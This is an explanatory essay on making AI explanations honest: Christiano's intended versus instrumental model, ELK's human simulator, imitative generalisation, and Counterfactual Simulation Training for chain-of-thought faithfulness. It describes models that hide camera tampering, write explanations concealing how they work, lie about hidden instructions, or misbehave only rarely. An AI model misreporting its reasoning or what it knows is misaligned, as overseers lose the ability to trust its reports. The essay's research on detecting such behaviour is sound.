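In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (May 2021), Christiano imagined a model that receives video of the past few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People supply the training answers. Suppose the model can infer that somebody is going to blackmail Alice. Christiano's "intended model" would translate its information about the world into ordinary language, and so would mention the blackmail when asked. His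 "instrumental model" would predict what the people supplying the answers would say, and so would leave out the blackmail if they would miss it. The two models give the same answers to questions that people answer correctly.

This differs slightly from Barnes's objection. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (June 2021), Christiano explained that he wanted the model to share what it knew about the world, not to say why it had made a decision. A model could share that knowledge well and still misreport its reasons. But as with oracles A and B, two models match on D and differ on D*.

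Christiano also gave two reasons to expect training to produce the instrumental model rather than the intended one. The first is that the instrumental model may be simpler. Both models need the same knowledge of the world, including knowledge of people. To answer a question, the instrumental model only has to look up what somebody would enter into the training data. The intended model also needs rules for translating everything it knows into human language. For illustration, Christiano supposed that specifying those rules takes 10,000 bits, while picking out the human answer takes 1,000. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the instrumental model's prior probability is 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the intended model.

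The other reason is that people make mistakes. When a training label is wrong, the instrumental model reproduces the error while the intended model gives the right answer, so the intended model gets less reward despite being more honest, as with oracle C. If developers keep adding data with such mistakes and don't correct for them, training will eventually settle on the instrumental model, however strongly the learner is biased towards the intended one.

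Christiano proposed a fix for each problem. For simplicity, he would train a model with two outputs, one for the intended answer and one for the human answer, and require them to agree on a set of reliable examples. Specifying both outputs takes 11,000 bits. But very few models of people would make the two outputs agree across a varied set of examples, so the requirement narrows down the model of people, which on his assumptions then takes 10,000 fewer bits to specify. The total is then no higher than for the instrumental model alone.

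This only removes its advantage. To favour the intended answers, Christiano would add cases that ordinary labellers get wrong, with correct labels from a slower and more careful process. The blackmail example would become part of the training data. He thought the details were unlikely to hold up, and that July a follow-up post, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identified many problems and ways to patch some of them.

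*Eliciting latent knowledge* develops the worry with a story about an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system searches for actions that lead to camera footage that looks good. Some of its plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a plan could produce good footage by tampering with the camera. So the developers train a second component, the reporter, to use the system's knowledge to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on situations that people understand.

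The report describes two reporters that training could produce. The direct translator converts the system's knowledge into terms people use. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. If people never mislabel a training example, both reporters fit the training data equally well, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find. When someone tampers with the camera too cleverly for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. In Ngo's scheme, the equivalent of a human simulator would be an oracle that predicts which explanation the judge would accept and writes that one.

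The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a possible way to tell these reporters apart. If two situations produce identical footage but the diamond is missing in only one, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers for irrelevant reasons, so variety alone would not show that it was reporting the system's knowledge.

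### Whether honesty carries over

Christiano treated it as an open question whether training would produce the instrumental model. He wrote that many machine learning researchers he had talked to who were optimistic about alignment expected sufficiently capable models to learn to report their beliefs honestly. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (July 2021) proposes testing this with a model that is trained on English and French text and has to answer questions in English about French sentences. The trainers can check its answers about grammar and the meanings of words, but not about tone. The model has some information about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. The experiment would test whether training on grammar and word meanings also makes the model answer honestly about tone.

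Christiano guessed that it would not. He thought the experiment would be much more likely to succeed if trainers also penalised implausible answers about tone, which they could recognise without knowing the right answer. The remaining models would either tell the truth or have "learned how to bullshit effectively". Since the model would already have to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest thing to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. People who spoke both languages could then check the answers about tone to find out which kind of model the experiment had produced.

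The penalty for implausible answers closely resembles Ngo's penalty for fishy explanations. But trainers also check the accuracy of some of the answers Christiano's model gives about French, and honesty could spread from those answers to the ones about tone. Ngo's oracle lacks this advantage because nobody checks its explanations for accuracy.

Some later evidence suggests that training a model to be honest in one area can make it more honest in others. In November 2025, Anthropic compared ways of making models more honest, using models that researchers had trained, for instance, to follow a hidden instruction and lie about it. The most effective methods trained the models to be honest on data unrelated to the tests. But the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the secrets. They would have nothing to check the model's answers against if only the model could answer the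 question.

In his June 2021 post, Christiano still believed that avoiding the instrumental model would require something like imitative generalisation. That method relies on people, rather than the network's bias, to get from D to D*.

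## Judging an explanation by the predictions people make with it

Imitative generalisation gives a candidate body of knowledge, z, a high score if people find it believable and get the right answers on D when they use it. A model then learns to copy the answers people give with the help of z.

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, started from the same difficulty as the husky example. He imagined D as forecasts from the last few years and D* as questions about the coming years that matter for planning. Training on D might favour the network with the smallest weights, the one that is easiest to find, or the one that works best when developers switch off random parts of it. Christiano thought none of these preferences came close to the ideal beliefs of a person who had learned from all of D. He wanted to replace the network's prior with that person's, and worked up to this through two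 easier problems.

### Two easier problems

If D and D* are both small, machine learning is unnecessary because a person can study everything in D and then predict each case in D* by hand. In the dog example, a labeller would look through the photographs, notice that the huskies look like wolves, and label the new photographs accordingly. Barnes assumes that her labellers don't know the names of the breeds but do know what dogs and breeds are, so they would not think that "husky" means snow.

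Suppose D is still small but D* has too many cases for people to forecast them all. The developers can pick cases from D* at random, pay people who have studied D to forecast them, and train a network to predict those forecasts. The network then predicts the forecasts people would make for the rest of D*.

For example, half of the 1,000 husky photographs in D* show a husky on snow and half show one on grass. If people label a random 200 of them, about 100 will show a husky on grass. A network that counted white pixels would label all of these differently from people, so training would steer it away from the snow rule. People have already generalised from huskies on snow to huskies on grass, and the network only has to predict their labels for similar photographs. *Notes on Learning the Prior* calls this interpolation.

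The LessWrong user ESRogs asked whether this only moved the problem to another network, since the network that predicts people's forecasts has the same strange prior as one that predicts events. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many IID samples from D* as they like. A rule that matches people's answers on a large sample will therefore usually match them on the rest.

The network's prior still has some influence. Another commenter pointed out that two networks with different architectures, trained on the same human answers, would almost certainly disagree about some inputs. Christiano had written that the generalisation now came "entirely from human beliefs", and explained elsewhere in the thread that he meant generalisation from one distribution to another. He also accepted that real cases will drift from the sample once people start using the network. He regarded this as the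 ordinary problem of making a model robust, and he aimed to reduce the original problem to that one.

### When D is too large to read

The important case is when D might contain billions of examples and a person has time to read only a few pages. Those pages are z, and they have to contain what the person would have learned from D. For forecasting, Christiano suggested that z might include explicit methods for extrapolating trends, a few background assumptions, and estimates of a wide range of quantities. In the dog example, z is a set of instructions with a description of each breed.

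Barnes gave Filan a different example. A model that has tried many physics problems might have found that starting from the conservation of energy works more often than starting from the forces. Its only argument for this may be its record, and people would have to go back through the problems to check. Doing so every time the question came up would take far too long. Imitative generalisation goes over the data once and records the lesson in z, where people can look it up.

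Labelling dog breeds doesn't require this method because, as Barnes says, developers could give the labellers a guide to the breeds or let them study D. Her method is for subjects that have no guide and whose patterns people could not work out for themselves.

To search for a good z, the developers need a way to score each candidate. Christiano proposed:

score(z) = log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

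The sum runs over the labelled examples in D, where x is a question and y is its correct answer. Prior(z) is the probability people give to z before they know how well it fits D. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person gives to the correct answer after reading z and accepting it as true. The z with the highest score is z*. A log probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so z scores lower if it is hard to believe or leaves people unsure of the correct answers.

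Both terms come from human judgement. The labels in D only determine which of people's probabilities count. Suppose a person who has read z thinks a photograph is 90% likely to show a husky and 10% likely to show a malamute. Then z gets log 0.9 for that photograph if the label is "husky" and log 0.1 if it is "malamute".

A person can supply these numbers without thinking about the whole of D. For each number, they look at one photograph and say what z implies about it, or read z by itself and say how plausible it is.

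### From human judgements to a trained model

People cannot judge every candidate z against every example, so the developers train models to predict their judgements. Barnes describes a procedure with three models, which works as follows:

1. People say how plausible they find various sets of instructions, and how likely various labels are if a given set is correct. One model learns to predict the plausibility judgements, and another learns to predict the judgements about labels.
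2. A search uses these two models to score candidates and find z*. As it reaches new candidates, people judge some of those as well, and the developers retrain both models.
3. People read z* and use it to label cases from D*.
4. A third model learns to predict those labels without reading z*, and then labels the rest of D*.

Step 2 retrains the models on fresh judgements so that their training data covers the kinds of z the search finds. Without those judgements, the search might settle on a peculiar z that scores highly only because the models are wrong about what people would think of it.

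Step 3 has no correct answers to compare people's predictions with. In his first summary of the method, Ngo wrote that z is tested by people's reasoning about the future. Another commenter corrected him, since nobody has the answers for the future yet. The developers test z on the past and then rely on people to apply it to the future.

Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask somebody for the probability that a page of instructions is correct, so her labellers compare two pages and pick the more plausible. Christiano notes that the search needs only the ratio between two priors. He adds that the model of people's labels only has to be accurate for instructions close to the current z, which may make it much easier to train. People could write candidate instructions or suggest changes to the current z, and a model could learn to make similar suggestions.

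### The match with Bayesian updating

The score is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. If the examples in D are independent of each other once we know z, then

P(z | D) ∝ Prior(z) × Π P(y | x, z)

where the product runs over the examples. Taking logs turns the product into Christiano's sum, plus a constant that is the same for every z. So z* is the z that people would consider most probable if they could update on the whole of D, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains.

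One commenter asked Barnes why she did not just ask people what they believed after looking at D. She replied that the method is for cases where people cannot take in all of D. They can still supply the prior and the probability of each answer given z, and the machine does the long calculation needed to update the prior.

This makes z sound like a single best guess, but Christiano wanted it to represent a full posterior, with probabilities spread over many theories. His example is a z that says R₀, the average number of people that one infected person goes on to infect, is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 3. In that case the prior term becomes a penalty for departing from what people believed before. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

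score(z) = −KL(z ‖ prior) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

KL(z ‖ prior) = Σ z(h) log [z(h) / prior(h)]

In the formula for KL, the sum runs over the theories h, and z(h) is the probability that z assigns to each. The penalty is zero if z leaves people's prior beliefs unchanged. If z puts all its probability on one theory, −KL is the log of that theory's prior, which gives the original score.

Barnes says this change makes the method reproduce a correct Bayesian update on all of D. The match is exact if each example's score is the average of log P(y | x, h) over the theories, weighted by z(h). The highest-scoring z then gives each theory its posterior probability.

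The difference between a best guess and a full posterior matters most when D leaves real doubt about which rule is right. Suppose two rules fit D perfectly, and people think one is 60% likely and the other 40%. A best guess would keep only the more likely rule, with no record of how close the choice was. People using a full posterior would still have the 60–40 split, so they would be unsure about any case on which the rules disagreed. Barnes told Filan that she did not intend the method to produce a single best estimate, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* says it is hard to see how the versions spelled out so far would produce anything else.

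### Scoring two husky instructions

Some made-up numbers show how the score treats the two husky rules. Take the 1,000 photographs of huskies on snow, and assume that both rules do equally well on the other breeds. People give the description of the dog a prior of one in a hundred, since "husky" could have been the name of many kinds of dog. They give the white-pixel rule one in a million. Either rule leads them to give the correct label a probability of 0.99 for each photograph. In natural logarithms, the scores are:

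| Instruction | Log prior | Fit to D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" | −4.6 | −10.1 | −14.7 |
| "Lots of white pixels in the bottom half" | −13.8 | −10.1 | −23.9 |

The description scores better than the alternative by 9.2 points, or odds of 10,000 to 1. The odds were the same before anyone looked at D, because both fit D equally well. When people then label D*, they will call a husky on grass a husky.

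The result is more fragile than those odds suggest. White pixels are easy to see, but a person who has only read a description may hesitate over an odd-looking dog. If the description gave people an average confidence of 0.98 instead of 0.99, its fit would fall to −20.2 and its score to −24.8. The white-pixel rule would then win with its score of −23.9. Such a small drop in confidence can change the result because the score counts it 1,000 times and the prior only once.

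Under Bayes' rule, enough evidence is supposed to overcome a prior, as it does here. But this evidence comes from photographs in which snow is a reliable sign of a husky, and it gives no information about grass. The search could still find better instructions. Instructions that also mentioned the ears and the tail might bring people's confidence back up to 0.99, though people may find a longer list of claims less probable. The prior can therefore exclude the snow rule only if some sensible z fits D nearly as well.

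### Three rules for two battles

A commenter on Barnes's post gave an even simpler example. In the past, an army of 50 soldiers beat an army of 5, and an army of 150 beat an army of 15. We want to predict the winner when 50 soldiers fight 10. The commenter listed three rules that fit both past battles:

- the side with more soldiers wins;
- a side with an even number of soldiers beats a side with an odd number, and any other battle is a toss-up;
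- a side exactly ten times as large as the other wins, and any other battle is a toss-up.

Each rule predicts both past results with certainty, so each gets a perfect fit of 0. They disagree about the next battle, between armies of 50 and 10. The larger-army rule predicts that the army of 50 will win. Under the other two rules it is a toss-up, because both numbers are even and 50 is only five times 10. Imitative generalisation chooses the larger-army rule because people think the other two are crazy.

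We can add the rule that every battle is a toss-up, which people may find quite plausible in advance. The data would help to reject it, because it gives each of the two past results a probability of one half. Together they have a probability of one quarter, so the rule's fit is log ¼, or about −1.4. After 20 battles that the larger army had won, the toss-up rule would be behind the larger-army rule by a factor of about a million, and hardly any prior could make up the difference. The rule about odd and even numbers would also fall behind once D included some battles between two even-numbered armies. With only the two battles in the example, the choice between the odd-even rule and the larger-army rule depends on the prior alone.

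### Why people have to use the explanation

The judge in Ngo's scheme would also think the white-pixel rule was crazy, but the judge's opinion affects only what the oracle writes. An oracle that counts white pixels can still avoid the penalty by writing about wolves. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions using z. If z describes a wolf-like dog, they look at the dog. The snow could influence their labels only if z mentioned it, and whoever judged z's plausibility could then object.

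Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong commenter, worried that the model that imitates people could itself store knowledge about the world, outside z, since such knowledge would help it make better predictions. Christiano replied that the model's only task is to predict what a person who has read z would say. Storing a fact about D that those people don't know would not improve its predictions. A fact that would help people predict has to go into z, where it can change their answers.

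This rule about training separates the two schemes. If the developers broke it and adjusted the imitating model to make it more accurate on D, the model could learn to count white pixels and ignore z, just as the oracle can ignore its own explanation. The commenter who invented the battles drew a similar contrast with Ngo's oracle. In imitative generalisation, the model that makes the final predictions gets no reward for being right about the world. It also doesn't write the explanation, so it cannot choose one that hides how it works.

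As a result, z* is a guide to what the deployed model will do. To predict how the model will label a husky on grass, we can ask what a person following z* would say, because such people supplied its training labels. This depends on people actually following z* and on the model being able to copy them. Barnes points out that if the model is not capable enough, how it generalises will depend partly on its limitations.

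The predictions may still be wrong. People can follow the instruction "if the bottom half is mostly white, answer 'husky'", and they would label every husky in D correctly. As Barnes told Filan, testing instructions on the training photographs doesn't distinguish the sensible description from the snow rule. To do that, the developers have to ask people separately whether the instructions are reasonable. If they skipped this step and chose the snow rule, the deployed model would mislabel huskies on grass, and half the labels in D* would be wrong even though the explanation matched the model's behaviour perfectly.

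Barnes gave Filan another example of instructions that pass the test of use. Suppose z says to copy the output of a large neural network that the developers have trained on D. People can easily follow this and will do as well on D as the network does. But they will also copy whatever it does on D*, which the developers still cannot foresee. Barnes said the human prior would have to count against simply trusting a network. If the network contains anything people could understand, a z that explains it should score higher than a z that tells them to trust the network. She thought this seemed possible but found it confusing, partly because nobody knew what form such a z should take.

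### A replacement for the oracle

Imitative generalisation does not explain the oracle the developers began with. If that oracle counts white pixels, it will keep counting them whatever description of huskies z* contains. Developers who kept the oracle and presented z* as its explanation would mislead people just as the oracle does.

They should use the model that learned from people who had read z*. Barnes describes it as approximating how a person would answer after looking at all the data in D. The answer to Ngo is therefore that imitative generalisation produces an explanation first and then another predictor, rather than trying to make an oracle's explanations honest.

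Even so, z* might not describe the computation inside the new model. If every husky in D* wore a blue collar and no other dog did, people following z* would look at the dog and ignore the collar. The model that imitates them might learn to detect blue collars instead, because this gives the same labels. z* would then correctly predict the model's label for every photograph in D*, but it would not be a faithful explanation, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, of how the model works. The mismatch would matter only for photographs outside D*, such as one of a husky with no collar.

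When that happens, the developers can ask people who don't already know the breeds to label some of the new photographs using the same z*, and then retrain the model. Barnes told Filan that people can check any of the model's predictions in the same way, by labelling the case themselves. This shows whether the model agrees with people who have read z*, but if z* is wrong about huskies, both will make the same mistake.

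### Failures too rare to appear in training

People cannot check every prediction, or they wouldn't need the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, raised the resulting problem in reply to Christiano's point about IID samples. He imagined a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. The model cannot tell training from deployment, but it could give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N).

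If N is 1,000, the model gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 questions on average. The chance that it gets through the 1,000 training questions without giving one is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. The chance that it gives at least one in the next 10,000 questions is about 63%. Drawing training and deployment questions from the same pool does not prevent this, because the training sample is too small to reliably reveal something so rare.

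Christiano agreed, writing that training on IID samples gives only "a bound on average quality", so developers need some other way to deal with failures that never show up in training. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, said that samples from the deployment distribution help a lot because they would make the model's behaviour correct with unlimited data. With finite data, training could still find a deceptive model that misbehaves some of the time.

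Rare failures need not involve deception. A commenter asked Christiano whether an image classifier trained by his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. He said it would, because the classifier only approximates its overseer's judgements, as existing classifiers do.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. In his interview with Filan, Christiano said that if individual decisions carry low stakes, developers can keep retraining a system while people use it, correcting its mistakes as they appear. One strange label in 10,000 is tolerable in a collection of dog photographs. But he also imagined a system that works well until, once in a quadrillion decisions, it starts killing everyone. Good average performance does not protect against such a failure. He preferred to group these failures with distribution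 shift, since in both cases the problem comes from something that was improbable in training.

Christiano defends imitative generalisation on the grounds that developers who want to find rare failures must be able to recognise them. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model behave badly, then train it to do better on those inputs. Christiano told Kokotajlo that it would not matter how well this worked if nobody could tell whether an answer was good or bad. People without z could not tell on the questions in D*, but with a good z* they could at least recognise a bad answer when the search found one.

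## Rewarding explanations that predict the model's own behaviour

Imitative generalisation replaces the oracle with a model that imitates people. Developers who want to keep the oracle can instead reward its explanations for helping an observer predict its answers. The two methods favour different explanations. For example, "I count white pixels" can help an observer predict an oracle's labels even if it doesn't help anyone identify dogs.

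In imitative generalisation, people who have read z try to give the correct answer, y. Here, the observer tries to give the oracle's own answer, ŷ. Developers therefore don't need correct labels for D*, because they can get ŷ for any question by asking the oracle. But a high score is no evidence that the oracle is right. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This policy isn't sensible, but an accurate statement of it shows people where the model will refuse too much or too little.

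*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) starts from the premise that a model's reasoning drives how it generalises. If so, someone who understands the reasoning can predict the model's answers to new inputs. Inferring a good explanation from good predictions is riskier, because an observer can predict well without learning anything from the explanation.

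### Predicting the model rather than the truth

An observer may predict a model's output just by knowing the right answer. Most people can tell whether a film review is favourable, so they can predict a good classifier's output without understanding how it works. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with this by balancing their test cases between the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, so that a participant who always gave the true label would do no better than chance. Hong and Roth address the same problem by telling participants to predict the robot's answer, not the answer they believe is correct. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that few studies test whether explanations help people predict the truth rather than the model's output.

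Hase and Bansal ran counterfactual simulation tests, which used edited inputs, and forward simulation tests. In the forward tests, participants studied 16 examples with explanations and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. Participants also made baseline predictions before they saw any explanations.

The researchers collected over 2,100 responses from 32 undergraduates, using film reviews and income records. They tested five explanation methods and found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME, the method that showed a classifier was using snow to identify wolves, raised the students' accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points. A method that compares each input with a similar known case raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 10 points.

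Participants also rated how well the explanations showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not seem to predict how much an explanation helped with counterfactual simulation. This is a problem for Ngo's scheme, because the judge can rely only on an impression of the explanation. The evidence is indirect, though, because the explanations came from algorithms rather than from a model trained to please the participants.

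### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also help an observer predict the answer by repeating it. "This is a husky because it looks like a husky" reveals the label but nothing about how the oracle chose it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang et al., 2020) found that human-written explanations usually do this. A model that saw only the explanation could predict the answer for about 85% of explanations in a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% in a set of questions about how one sentence relates to another.

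The researchers didn't regard a leak as a fault in the explanation, but they wanted a score that controlled for it. For each example, they checked whether the simulator predicted the model's output correctly with the explanation, and again without it. The gain is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. They then separated the explanations that leaked the answer from those that did not, and gave the two groups equal weight:

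LAS = ½ (average gain with a leak + average gain without a leak)

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak the answer and produce a total gain of 45, while the other ten produce no gain. The simple average gain is 0.45, but LAS gives the two groups' averages equal weight, so it is ½ (0.5 + 0) = 0.25.

Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that helped a simulator predict the model's output, with a penalty for merely restating that output. This raised LAS in some settings. Restating the output is less useful when the simulator must predict the model's answer to a changed input, because that answer may differ from the original.

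### The five steps of Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts used the test on changed inputs to train a model's chain of thought. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks what would happen to the Sun's pull on Mars if the Sun were twice as massive. The wrong option, "four times as much", has the comment "# correct answer, do not show to LLM" next to it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b chooses this option when the comment is present, but chooses "twice as much" when it is removed. Before training, its chain of thought contained only the claim that the first option was correct.

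The method, Counterfactual Simulation Training or CST, works as follows:

1. Pair each question with a changed version. In the cue experiments, the original question contains a cue such as the comment, and the changed version leaves it out.
2. Have the model answer both questions, writing out its reasoning each time.
3. Give a simulator the original question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and ask it to predict the model's answer to the changed question.
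4. Where the simulator gets this wrong, rewrite the original reasoning until the simulator gets it right.
5. Train the model to write the reasoning that worked and avoid the reasoning that failed, then repeat from step 2.

For step 3, let x_o, r_o and y_o be the original question, reasoning and answer, and let x_c and y_c be the changed question and the model's answer to it. If g is the simulator, the score is

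F_reasoning = 1[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c]

which equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A second simulator makes the same prediction without the reasoning:

F_outcome = 1[g(x_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c]

The reward depends on both scores, so reasoning earns most when the simulator would have been wrong without it.

| Prediction with reasoning | Prediction without reasoning | Reward |
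|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 5 |
| right | right | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | −1 |
| wrong | right | −5 |

In step 4, an untrained copy of the model does the rewriting, with up to ten attempts for each question. If the cue changed the answer, the instructions tell it to begin with the reasoning from the run without the cue, say that it will change its answer because of the cue, and finish with the original answer. If the cue had no effect, the rewrite must say so. Nearly all rewrites succeeded in the cue experiments.

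A rewritten text correctly reports that the cue changed the answer. It also implies that the model first worked out one answer and then decided to defer to the cue, but the rewriter built this sequence from two separate runs. Training could make the model actually follow this sequence, since it learns to write those steps before it answers, but the simulator's score does not measure whether that happens.

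The training loss in step 5 combines a good example, marked +, with a bad one, marked −:

L = −R⁺ log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR⁻ log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

Here p is the probability that the model writes the given reasoning and answer, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the sizes of the rewards in the table. The first term falls as the good text becomes more likely, and the second falls as the bad text becomes less likely. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm from becoming infinite. Hase and Potts set λ, the weight on bad examples, to 0.4. They ran up to six rounds, typically with 1,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions.

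### Large gains on cues

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), two ethics datasets and a law dataset. Every question had two options, and the cue usually pointed to the wrong one.

The six training cues included a tick beside an option, a fake answer key and the opinion of a named professor. Six other cues appeared only in testing. In one, the user had consulted a ouija board. In another, the user's boss was threatening to fire them unless they could explain why a certain answer was right. On average, the training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on 35% of MMLU questions, and the test-only cues changed it on 16%. By comparison, its answer changed 4% of the time when the researchers just ran the same question twice.

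Because most answers do not change, a simulator could do fairly well by always predicting that the cue had no effect. With the training cues, it would be right about 65% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore used the geometric mean, or G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator labels as influenced, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it labels as uninfluenced. A simulator that labels every answer as uninfluenced has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is also 0.

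In the main result, the simulator's accuracy rose by 35 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b on SNLI. Recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms on only 3% of uninfluenced answers. G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The simulator given only the answers hardly improved, so the gains came from the reasoning text.

The improvement carried over to the held-out cues and to new subjects. After a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, was trained only on MMLU, its G-mean on medical exam questions rose from 25% to 72%. Describing the simulation test in the largest Qwen3 model's instructions raised its G-mean by only 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

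Without rewriting, reinforcement learning with the same reward took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, which the full method reached in two hours. It also levelled off at about 67% on held-out cues, compared with 81% with rewriting. Rewriting gives the model examples of faithful explanations to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning alone can only reward those the model happens to produce.

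An earlier method, verbalisation fine-tuning, also rewrites reasoning to acknowledge a cue's influence. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced it in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). Their judge checks whether the reasoning explicitly acknowledges the cue, whereas CST tests whether a simulator can predict what happens without the cue. When Hase and Potts compared the two on MMLU, CST had higher recall and fewer false alarms. One likely reason is that CST also trains on cases where the cue had no effect, and penalises reasoning that leads the simulator to predict that it did.

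CST worked much less well on dissuading cues, which argue against an option (for example, a professor says that the answer is not A). These changed the largest Qwen3 model's answers about as often as ordinary cues did, 18% of the time against 22%. Training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for the ordinary cues, but only from 53% to 57% for the dissuading ones. The model had trained on the same four dissuading cues and learned the training examples perfectly, but the improvement did not carry over to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that this is because language models have difficulty with negation.

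### Small gains on other changes

A cue is easy to report because it stands out from the rest of the question. Hase and Potts also had a language model write more varied changes, such as replacing "most likely" with "least likely" or one substance with another. They kept only questions that the simulator and the model giving the explanations answered differently, so that the simulator could not predict the model's answers from its own knowledge.

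On these questions, the simulator's accuracy on SNLI rose by only about 2 points, and not all of that came from better reasoning text. The accuracy gained by seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on one of the ethics sets. On the other ethics set and the law questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly. *Would this change your answer?* reports mixed results from training on open-ended explanations. It cites the difference between 35 points and 2 as evidence that strong results with hints may overstate how well a method works in general.

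One SNLI question shows how training improved an explanation. A man with a backpack is looking at white objects on the ground, and the model has to say whether it follows that he is hiking. It says no. Before training, its reason was that he might be on a street. A second version of the question put him on a mountain trail, so the simulator expected the model to say yes, but it said no again. After training, the model's reason was that he might just be standing there, which still applies on a trail, and the simulator correctly predicted the model's answer to the second version.

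Another experiment suggests why the gains are so small. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to say in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen, and could only guess which cue to discuss. If it wrote that it would defer to a comment marking the right answer, but the changed question quoted a professor instead, its explanation did not help predict its answer. A short explanation cannot cover every possible change, and a model can only learn to mention changes it has some reason to expect.

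Developers could instead ask about each change directly. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains an observer, which shares a model with the assistant, to estimate the probability that the assistant will behave in a certain way on an edited input. The reward is a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the estimated probability and the measured one. If the estimate is 90% and the assistant behaves that way 70% of the time, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. With this method, an explanation doesn't have to anticipate the change, but the person asking has to think of it.

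### The husky oracles again

The earlier scoring of oracles A, B and C gave the highest reward to A and B, which both wrote "wolf-like dog". Suppose we now use CST's rewards and show each oracle a husky on snow, then the same dog on grass, with "husky" and "malamute" as the only possible labels. All three label the dog "husky" on snow. On grass, A gives the same label, while B and C switch to "malamute". A simulator given only the first label predicts "husky" again.

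| Oracle | What it uses | What it writes | Simulator with explanation | Simulator without explanation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat and ears | "wolf-like dog" | right | right | 1 |
| B | snow | "wolf-like dog" | wrong | wrong | −1 |
| C | snow | "many white pixels" | right | wrong | 5 |

This reward separates B from C in the right direction. An oracle that counts white pixels now does better by admitting it.

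But C also earns more than A, because an explanation earns the most when the behaviour would otherwise be surprising. Hase and Potts noticed that this encourages the model both to be influenced by cues and to admit it, since an explanation usually earns the reward of 5 when a cue has changed the answer. They chose 5 because it kept how often cues influenced answers roughly constant in large enough models. A higher reward can make models follow cues more often, while a lower one can reduce the influence of cues and still improve the simulator's accuracy. They also trained on the model's answers to the changed questions to keep those answers stable.

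The reward still depends only on the oracle's answers and explanations for the training pairs. Another oracle might count white pixels but also answer "husky" whenever it sees a sledge, and write "many white pixels" every time. If the developers only swap snow for grass and none of the photographs contains a sledge, this oracle gives the same outputs as C and earns the same reward. An observer who trusts its explanation will wrongly predict its answer for a malamute standing beside a sledge on a lawn.

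Adding pairs with sledges would separate these two oracles, just as adding huskies on grass to D separated A from B. This is easier here because developers can make and test as many changed photographs as they like without labelling them, though they still have to choose what to change. Hase and Potts found that training on cues did not improve results on the more varied changes, or vice versa, and suggest that such methods may need widely varied training data.

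### Changing the behaviour to match the explanation

After CST, gpt-oss-120b still gets the question about Mars wrong, answering "four times as much". But its chain of thought now includes the correct calculation that doubling the Sun's mass would double the pull. It also includes a remark that the comment "seems wrong physically" and a decision to follow the comment anyway. Hase and Potts deliberately take no position on what evidence a model should rely on. They want its reasoning to show whether it relied on the cue. A reader who sees the admission can reject the answer, and in this case can also find the right one in the chain of thought.

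Oracle C's admission gives a reader reason to distrust its label for a husky on grass, but it doesn't help the reader find the correct label.

Pres and colleagues considered training a model's explanations to fit its behaviour, as well as training its behaviour to fit its explanations. To test the first approach, they trained a model to produce flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias. For half of the coins, the model also learned to state the bias. For 40 of the others, they rewarded it for stating a bias that predicted its own flips. They left the last ten coins out of the reward training. On those ten, R², a measure of how closely the stated biases matched the model's flips, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Directly teaching a model the true biases of the 40 coins gave nearly the same R², 0.62.

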